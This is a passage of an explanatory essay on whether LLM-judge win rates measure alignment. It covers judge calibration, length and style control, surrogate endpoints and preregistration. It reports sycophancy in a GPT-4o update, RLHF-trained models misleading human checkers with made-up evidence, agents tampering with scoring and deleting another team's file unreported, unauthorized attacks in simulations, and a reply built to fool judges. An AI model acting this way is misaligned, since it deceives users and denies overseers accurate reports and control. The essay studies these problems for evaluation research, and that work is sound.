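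Arawjo also gives a way to tell whether a judge is worth using. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, then N_lab human labels among N judged items are worth about

N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

labels without the judge. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it falls below 0.2. For two evenly matched models and a judge with even errors, those thresholds correspond to agreement with people on roughly 82% and 72% of pairs. The 80% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 would just miss the target, and 100 labels out of 805 prompts would be worth about 146. The 66% to 67% that Sun and colleagues found for three judges of data analyses would fall below the floor, and the same 100 labels would be worth about 111.

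The paper's strongest evidence concerns what happens without a correction. Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people on a sample, then run their statistics on its raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, this practice produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random error produces averages that vary little, so even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant. For two-way verdicts, which make up most win rates, better agreement reduced the risk. But at a Cohen's κ of 0.81 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect), the false-positive rate could still be about 37%, compared with a nominal rate of 5%.

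A test on real essays shows how judge errors can mislead a careful researcher. Arawjo took 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored the essays, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo then averaged the scores that six LLM judges gave the essays. In a sample of 30 essays per topic, this average agreed with the raters at κ = 0.66, a level that many researchers would accept. But the uncorrected judge scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges scored one topic too high and another slightly too low. After correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the exercise with 300 different samples of labelled essays, and the corrected analysis would have led to a false finding in 3.7% of them.

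The four topics correspond to the models in an alignment paper. A judge's errors make comparisons between models misleading unless they are the same for every model, in which case they cancel. An overall agreement rate does not show whether the errors are the same.

### Removing length and style by regression

Length control takes a different route and needs no human labels. The researcher names a suspected bias, estimates how strongly it affects the verdicts, and subtracts it. Dubois and colleagues fit the following regression to the AlpacaEval verdicts:

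P(new model wins on prompt x) = σ(a + φ·tanh(ΔL/s) + bγₓ).

Here a is the new model's general advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off, making a long answer even longer has little further effect. φ measures how much length matters, γₓ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and b is the new model's sensitivity to that difficulty. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set ΔL to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts.

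Controlling for answer length can change win rates substantially. One open model built on Mistral had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for GPT-4's June 2023 version. The Mistral model's answers were more than twice as long. After length control, the two win rates were nearly equal, at 30.0% and 30.2%.

Dubois and colleagues also asked the same models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible. A measure that ignores padding should hardly change between the two instructions.

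| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The range shrank from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline. For the other three models it stayed about as wide in points, though it was smaller relative to their higher win rates. The detailed answers may really have been better, or the regression may have left some of the bias in place, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

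Someone could also game the method by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to the answers' short length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9% under an unprotected version of the regression. Adding a penalty on φ reduced it to 12.2%.

Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the site's Bradley–Terry model: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that model i beats model j becomes

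σ(s_i − s_j + γ·z),

where z holds the differences in style and γ their estimated effects. They divide each difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so that 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one. Length turned out to matter far more than the other features. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

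Both regressions assume that, after controlling for the model and the other terms, any remaining link between length and winning is bias. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that this may be false, because a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. A regression that treats length as style would also subtract some of that quality. They call their analysis observational and propose randomized trials to address this.

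Length control and calibration also have different goals. Calibration treats human preference as the truth, including any liking for long answers, while style control treats part of that preference as an error. AlpacaEval's developers at first left length alone because people showed a similar bias in their data. They added length control after models on the leaderboard had exploited the judge's bias further than the developers thought people would have allowed. Researchers who use either correction should therefore state whether they want to predict what people would choose or estimate what people would choose if the answers looked alike.

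### Modelling people and judges together

One way to keep the two goals apart is to put human and LLM graders into the same regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a Bayesian version. For pairwise verdicts, the log-odds that a grader picks the first answer are

β₀ + (effect of the model pair) + (grader's lean towards the first answer) + (grader's length slope) × (difference in length).

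The model gives each grader a separate length slope. If people's slope is 0.2 and the judge's is 0.6, the excess of 0.4 is the judge's bias, and a researcher can remove that part without removing people's taste for detail. The model treats the slopes as draws from a common distribution, so the estimate for a grader with few verdicts also uses information from the other graders. It estimates each quantity as a range of plausible values with probabilities instead of a single number.

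Each model pair also has its own term, so the analysis can reveal circular preferences, which a Bradley–Terry model assumes cannot occur. Additional terms can capture other suspected biases, such as a judge's preference for answers from its own model family.

The paper's examples all use simulated data, in which the researchers put in the biases that the model then found, so they show that the method can work but not how large such biases are in practice. Like length control, the method can only remove biases that someone has thought to include. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require anyone to identify the bias first. In another of Arawjo's examples, with simulated scores, a judge's bias toward long answers almost exactly cancelled the benefit of a plainer writing style. Fifteen human labels for each style were enough to recover most of the benefit, though nobody had specified length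 as a bias. Over repeated samples, however, the correction changed the verdict only about 63% of the time.

### Where the corrections fail

Every method that uses calibration inherits the faults of the human labels. Lee and colleagues treat those labels as the truth and assume that annotators agree or that a fixed rule settles their disputes, but annotators often disagree on open-ended requests. If each label comes from one annotator, the corrected figure estimates how often a randomly chosen annotator would prefer the new model. If the annotators reward a confident tone over accuracy, even a perfect correction will reproduce that mistake.

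The correction can also fail because error rates may differ from one model to the next. Suppose that people like two new models exactly as much as the baseline. Researchers calibrate the judge on the first model, find that q₁ = q₀ = 0.8, and use those values for the second as well. But the second model writes longer answers, for which the true values are q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. The judge gives it a win rate of 60%, which the formula changes to 67%. The true win rate is 50%, so the correction increases the error from 10 to 17 percentage points. A paper that compares ten versions of a training method would need to check the error rates for each one.

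Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style and the type of prompt can change the error rates. They suggest dividing the pairs into groups, such as short and long answers, correcting the win rate within each group and then averaging. This works if the researchers choose the right groups and have enough human labels for each one. Judges also agree less with people when the two models are close in strength, so error rates measured on models of very different strength will understate the judge's errors on two checkpoints of the same model.

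New kinds of text can change a judge's error rates even more. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked LLM judges of harmfulness against 6,642 human-verified labels. The texts came from models with different styles and from attacks that distort the output, and some of the scenarios were ambiguous. Under these combined shifts the judges often performed close to chance, although earlier work had reported high agreement with people. These judges labelled single answers as harmful or not, so the figures don't carry over to win rates. But the result shows that a judge that agrees well with people on one collection of text may not do so on another, which matters here because preference training changes the kind of text a model produces.

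Newer models don't always make better judges, so corrections may not matter less each year. In Lee and colleagues' ranking test, GPT-4.1 did far better without correction than the newer Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published a harder test in *TASTE*, which asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. To get reliable labels, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only judgments that the researchers held with strong confidence. Even so, they estimate that people agree with the labels only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs.

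With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing, and judging research proposals is probably harder than judging most chat answers. But the Rogan–Gladen formula can't usefully correct a judge this inaccurate. If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and the formula multiplies any error in the observed win rate by five. If both are 0.5, the denominator is zero, and the verdicts contain no information about what people prefer.

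## The case that winning is a poor stand-in for alignment

Correcting a judge's errors gives a better estimate of how often people prefer the new model's answers. Sceptics reply that even a perfect estimate may not show an alignment gain, because people can prefer answers that are false, flattering or harmful. Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, indirect measures of health that a treatment can improve while harming the patient.

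### What makes a surrogate valid

The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed those beats. The trial's researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned the patients whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed to either a drug or a placebo. Encainide and flecainide more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

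A simple formula shows what went wrong:

outcome = a × surrogate + b × treatment.

If a treatment changes the surrogate by ΔS, it changes the outcome by aΔS + b, where a is the link between surrogate and outcome among people who have had the same treatment, and b is the treatment's effect by all other routes. Doctors had good evidence about a, since patients with fewer irregular beats did live longer, but little about b, which turned out to be large and harmful. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed what became the standard criterion for a valid surrogate, which is that the treatment should make no further difference to the outcome among patients with the same value of the surrogate, so b must be zero.

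A win rate used to measure alignment is a surrogate, like a blood test used in place of a health outcome in a medical trial. The treatment is a training method, and the outcome is how far the model behaves as intended. Correlations across many different models mostly show whether models with higher win rates also behave better, not what a particular training method does to honesty or harm. Medical researchers check a surrogate by collecting many trials and asking whether the treatments that improve it most also improve the outcome most. The equivalent here would be to apply many training methods and measure how much each one changes both the win rate and the behaviour that matters.

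### SOS-Bench

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues ran a small version of that check in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They measured helpfulness by instruction following, honesty by world knowledge, and harmlessness by safety tests. They counted one model as better aligned than another if it did better on all three.

The SOS-Bench benchmark combines 19 existing test sets for a total of 152,380 questions, all with known correct answers. About 129,000 of them concern safety, including harmful requests, toxic language and social stereotypes. Another 22,550 test knowledge, which here includes mathematics, coding and reasoning. Only 740 test instruction following, so those scores have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, compared with 0.3 for safety and 0.5 for knowledge.

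Feuer and colleagues compared public rankings of eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, correlated at 0.94. Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, which both use preferences, correlated at 0.81. Correlations between the two kinds of ranking were lower, and Arena-Hard's were the lowest, at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. With only eight models, though, a measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

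The training experiments are more informative because they vary the training itself. Feuer and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, before and after DPO on the same preference data. The versions had first been given supervised fine-tuning on three different data sets. The win rates come from Arena-Hard with its usual judge and baseline.

| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard win rate | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
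|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

DPO raised all three win rates and lowered all three knowledge scores. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. Safety improved, most of all in the model whose win rate rose most, which is a point in favour of win rates.

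After DPO, the model trained on the Tulu data set scored higher on SOS-Bench than the one trained on Magpie in knowledge, instruction following and safety, each time by more than the margin of error. Yet the Magpie model won 40.8% of its comparisons and the Tulu model only 12.4%, so a researcher choosing between them by win rate would have picked the one with the lower alignment scores.

According to the abstract, judge preferences do not correlate with safety, knowledge or instruction following. Calculated across the six models in the table, win rate has a correlation of −0.62 with knowledge, −0.58 with instruction following and −0.18 with safety. Six closely related models are too few to establish any of these figures, but none is the strong positive correlation that a good stand-in should have.

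Feuer and colleagues also trained the UltraChat model with four alternatives to DPO.

| Method | Arena-Hard win rate | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |

The five methods' order by win rate is almost the reverse of their order on knowledge and on instruction following (a rank correlation of −0.9 for each, p = 0.08). IPO had the highest win rate and the best safety score, but the worst scores on knowledge and instruction following. The differences are small, however, and come from only one starting model. The paper also gives the DPO model a safety score of 48.5 in one place and 46.8 in another. The starting score was 47.9, so it is unclear whether DPO made this model safer.

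### How the judges weighed style against facts

Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions to find out what the judges were rewarding. Each judge had to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Across the models they tested, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

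These correlations don't prove that style drove the verdicts, because a judge's overall preference for an answer may raise its style rating. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, the ratings for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that a general impression influenced all three. The safety ratings were almost unrelated to the others.

In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the Magpie model's post-DPO answers in one of four ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96% and a concise rewrite cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%, and making the vocabulary repetitive cut it by 8%.

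The gap between sarcasm and factual error is striking, but the changes were not equally large. Sarcasm affected every sentence, while the factual error could be one line in a long answer. In the paper's example, a page of advice on building a chatbot is unchanged except that it now recommends formatting the data inconsistently. The instructions for the concise version also told the rewriting model to remove "helpful tips", so those answers lost some substance. The new judging instructions dropped a step in which Arena-Hard's judge writes its own answer and looks for mistakes, which might have caught more of the errors. The experiment shows that this judge often let a serious error pass, but not that a judge would generally prefer a well-written falsehood to a plain truth.

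### Later tests of the judges

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, a follow-up on Arena-Hard, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each overall verdict from the same judge's ratings on the five criteria. The ratings left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini, and 52% and 71% for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, two open models that reason before answering. Most of the criteria also correlated above 0.93 with each other. These results make it harder to blame style in particular. The judges seem to have blurred the criteria together, and their verdicts also depended on something the criteria didn't capture.

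*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) isolated the effect of formatting by showing model judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown such as headings and bold text. The share of verdicts for markdown exceeded the share for plain prose by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 40 for Llama 3.3, but only 10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The human sample is tiny, but the judges' preference is too strong to dismiss. The judges also responded to substance, since they nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one.

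Other recent work finds that the problem persists in judges newer than those of 2024. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases tested, and *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) finds that writing style sways LLM judges of scientific ideas.

Telling the judge to put accuracy first may not help much. Yorke tried this with GPT-4.1 as the judge of two OpenAI models, and the average score moved by only half a point. The outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, not far above the roughly 20% that change on a rerun with the same instructions. Perhaps the judge already preferred the more accurate answer in most cases, or perhaps it formed the same general impression under both sets of instructions. We can't tell which without known correct answers.

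A high rate of agreement with human labels doesn't prove that a judge measures the intended quality either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scoring rules that could not detect that quality still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets.

The most extreme failure is in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, but only because the reply was designed to fool the judge.

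### When human approval rises and something else gets worse

Better judges would not answer the sceptics if human approval is itself a poor stand-in for alignment. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

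OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their usage and their preferences in side-by-side comparisons. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

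The training helps explain why the user trial missed the problem. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to decide whether the training had worked. If users reward flattery, that test will count more flattery as an improvement.

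OpenAI published no figures, so we don't know how strongly users preferred the update or how much of that preference was due to flattery. Still, the company concluded that problems such as deception and sycophancy should be able to block a launch even when user preferences look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between approval and correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged whether 250 outputs from each model, before and after RLHF, were correct, without knowing which version had produced them. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues ran the question-answering experiment with two reward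 models, one fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

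Actual correctness hardly changed. The question-answering model had learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests people wrote to check it, but still failed the full set of tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original training setup. The software cut the passages so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model never saw the passage at all. Under those conditions, a model can earn more reward by being persuasive but has little chance to earn it by being right. When they repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49%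 to 72% as the reward increased. They found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But human approval of the models that Wen and colleagues trained still rose by 6 to 14 points with almost no gain in correctness, and a researcher who measured only approval would have reported progress. It is unknown how often ordinary RLHF produces such models, though Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

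### Measuring misbehaviour directly

A direct endpoint counts the behaviour researchers care about. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it.

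OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0% for the newer Gemini 4 Neon. Unlike a win rate, these figures can be understood without a baseline. A judge who compared only the agents' final messages could also have missed the deleted file, since the agent did free up the space.

With only twenty-five scenarios, small differences between the best models mean little. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 0.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to come from one scenario.

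One direct measure can't stand in for all the others. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than two older OpenAI models did in the institute's simulated cybersecurity exercises, where Astra's cyber safeguards were turned off. A newer model can therefore be more capable and still behave worse in a specific respect, and researchers will find this only if they test for it.

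Training research can also measure alignment failures directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues asked AI agents at Anthropic to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Because the study measures each named failure, readers can see what the training improved. A higher win rate would not have shown whether the models had become less deceptive or merely more pleasant.

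### The defenders' reply

Defenders of win rates can answer that the alternatives are also stand-ins for alignment. They have a good case against SOS-Bench, which treats knowledge as a measure of honesty. Feuer and colleagues argue that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. But a model that knows the truth can still lie, and a model that admits its ignorance is honest but would score badly. A drop of one or two points on exam questions after DPO is a loss of capability, and it may not show whether the model has become less truthful.

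The safety score has similar problems. One of its tests, WMDP, asks about knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and a model scores higher by getting more answers wrong, so making it more ignorant would improve its safety score. Refusal rates can mislead too, since a model that refuses every request avoids helping criminals but is useless to everyone else. Cheating rates are partly a stand-in for how a model behaves when more is at stake. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible, but a model might also behave differently when the stakes are real or when it recognizes a test.

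Direct tests are also subject to judge error. A judge, often another language model, has to decide whether an agent cheated or an answer was harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* showed that LLM judges of harm can perform close to chance on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Defenders of win rates are right that no available test measures alignment itself, but some tests leave out more than others. A cheating test may not predict cheating elsewhere, but it records some cheating, whereas a win rate on chat prompts may record none. The theorem in favour of win rates doesn't answer this objection, because it applies only when researchers have nothing but preferences, and they can also check facts or record what an agent did.

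### Why harms need their own endpoint

Clinical trial reports list side effects separately, even when the treatment works. A patient may accept nausea for a longer life but needs to know about both. If a trial reported only whether patients preferred the new drug overall, doctors could not tell a safe drug with a modest benefit from a dangerous one with a large benefit.

A win rate counts benefits and harms equally in each comparison, so rare harms have very little effect on it. Suppose that 2% of a benchmark's prompts invite serious harm, and a new model answers all of them dangerously but wins 60% of the other comparisons. Even if the judge marks every dangerous answer as a loss, the win rate falls only from 60% to 58.8%, and a paper would still report a clear improvement. On Arena-Hard the effect may be even smaller, because its mostly technical prompts give a model few chances to do harm.

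Some harms even raise a model's win rate. A user may enjoy flattery or be persuaded by a false argument, and so prefer an answer because of its fault. Neither more prompts nor a judge that matches people perfectly would solve the problem of sycophancy, because people prefer the harmful answer.

Measuring harm separately requires enough prompts or tasks that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. If none of 500 answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 in every million, using the statisticians' rule of dividing three by the number of trials. Researchers also need to run the same test on the model before training, so they can tell whether the training caused the harm or failed to remove it.

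The safety results should include both how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones, because either rate is easy to improve by worsening the other. Researchers who claim that a method improves alignment in general would also have to test for false statements and sycophancy. Those who claim only that it makes answers more appealing need less evidence of benefit, but users still need to know whether the method made the model more dangerous.

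## The case for running comparisons like clinical trials

Some critics think the main fault of win-rate studies is procedural. In most alignment papers, nothing stops the researchers from choosing the judge, the prompts, the baseline and the scoring rule after seeing how each choice affects the result. In the earlier example with ten prompts, the win rate ranged from 36% to 60% depending on the scoring rule. With those four rules, three judges, three sets of prompts and two baselines, a researcher has 72 possible results to choose from.

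Picking among results can mislead even when nobody cheats, because each choice can look sensible on its own, and researchers who believe in their method will easily find reasons for the choice that favours it. Correcting for the judge's errors doesn't solve the problem, because researchers can pick among corrected results too. The proposed remedy is preregistration, which means recording the endpoint, the comparison and the analysis in a dated public record before seeing any results.

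### Why trials came to require registration

Most clinical trials measure many outcomes, and some will look good by chance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of 102 trials' protocols with their published reports. In 62% of the reports, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. In another group of 48 trials, primary outcomes differed between protocol and report in 40%. None of the 150 reports mentioned any change.

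A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers must name their primary and secondary outcomes in advance. Shortly after 2001, many leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only 2 (8%) did. The trials' investigators had registered all 25 later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

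Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If those teams had been free to present that outcome as the main one, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) would have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the decline. Later trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). A shortage of promising drugs was also an unlikely cause, since US regulators had already approved all the treatments. Better routine care is harder to rule out, because it leaves a new drug less room to help. The NHLBI had also become more closely involved in running its trials. Because registration began around 2000, the study can't separate its effect from those of other changes at that time, and Kaplan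 and Irvin say they cannot claim that registration caused the decline.

The shift away from surrogate outcomes explains little of the decline. In their list of trials, the primary outcome was a surrogate, such as blood pressure or artery width, in 16 of the 30 early trials and 4 of the 25 later ones. Surrogates are often easier to improve than survival. But among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks, the share showing a benefit still fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

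None of this shows how much the gains in alignment papers would shrink if the comparisons were registered in advance. But alignment researchers have more room than trial teams to search for a good result, because they can rerun a benchmark in minutes with a different judge. A trial team can't treat the same patients again from the start.

### What CONSORT would ask of a win-rate paper

CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for reporting randomized trials. About a third of the 30 items in the 2025 version apply directly to win-rate studies.

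| CONSORT item | Subject | What it would demand of a win-rate paper |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Protocol and analysis plan | A link to a dated plan, written before anyone ran the judge on the test prompts |
| 10 | Changes after the start | Each later change of judge, prompts, baseline or scoring rule, with the reason and whether the researchers had already seen results |
| 13 | Intervention and comparator | Training data, settings and tuning effort for the baseline as well as the new model |
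| 14 | Outcomes | One primary win rate, fully defined, with all others labelled secondary |
| 15 and 27 | Harms | A definition and a test for each harm, and the results for both models |
| 16 | Sample size and early looks | The smallest gain worth detecting, the number of prompts this requires, and any looks at partial results |
| 20 | Blinding | What the judge could see or infer about which model wrote each answer |
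| 26 | Effect size and precision | The win rate with a confidence interval, and the number of prompts with usable verdicts |
| 30 | Limitations, including multiplicity | The number of judges, benchmarks, baselines and versions that the researchers tried, including any they left out |

Under Item 14, "blood pressure" is not a complete outcome for a trial. Hopewell and colleagues ask for the quantity measured and the instrument, how each patient's measurement enters the analysis, how patients' results are combined, and when the measurement is taken. "Win rate on Arena-Hard" is similarly incomplete. A full definition would include the judge's version and instructions, the score each prompt receives after the judge has seen the responses in both orders, how the scores are averaged, and which checkpoint the researchers tested.

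Item 10 allows researchers to change their plans, for example if a company withdraws a judge halfway through a study. The timing matters because a change made before anyone has seen results can't favour one side on purpose.

Part of item 16 covers checking results before all the data is in, which is an easy habit to fall into. If researchers test the data at five points as it accumulates and treat p < 0.05 at any of them as success, the overall false positive rate is about 19% instead of 5%, according to Hopewell and colleagues. A team that judges 100 prompts, checks the result and adds more prompts if it isn't yet significant runs the same kind of risk.

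CONSORT is a guideline for reporting. Hopewell and colleagues write that it "does not specify correct methods to be applied universally" and is not meant for scoring a study's quality. A paper could use a biased judge and a weak baseline and still satisfy every line of the table, as long as it described them fully. Readers could then see these weaknesses, which they often can't now.

There is some evidence that such checklists improve reporting. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 16,604 trials, which found that journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items. The authors add that this can't prove cause and effect, and more careful journals may have been quicker to endorse CONSORT.

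### Preregistration in AI research

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed preregistration for research on natural language processing and argued for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before there are results. Few researchers took this up, but two papers from 2026 show what preregistration can and can't do when a language model is the measuring instrument.

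However, a plan protects against searching only if the researchers haven't already seen the data. Anyone can try fifty instructions on an existing judge and register the best one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest using a judge that doesn't exist yet. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model to come out. In their study, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days.

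Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was AI-generated, though all were from 2020, before public chatbots. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models and counted a false finding if a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-generated or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

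A set-up that gave a false finding on one model did not do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). The researchers also registered the experiment in March 2026, and six of seven false findings disappeared on the first eligible model released afterwards.

The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that guessed at random would pick the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so most false findings caused by luck would also disappear on a second try. Thomas and colleagues put the threshold for statistical significance at 59%, and only two of their diary results reached it. The review task doesn't have this problem, because every "AI" label there was an error. In both tasks, though, about a quarter of the false findings carried over to the next model.

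Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false finding under at least one set-up, so a researcher free to search through set-ups could have found one.

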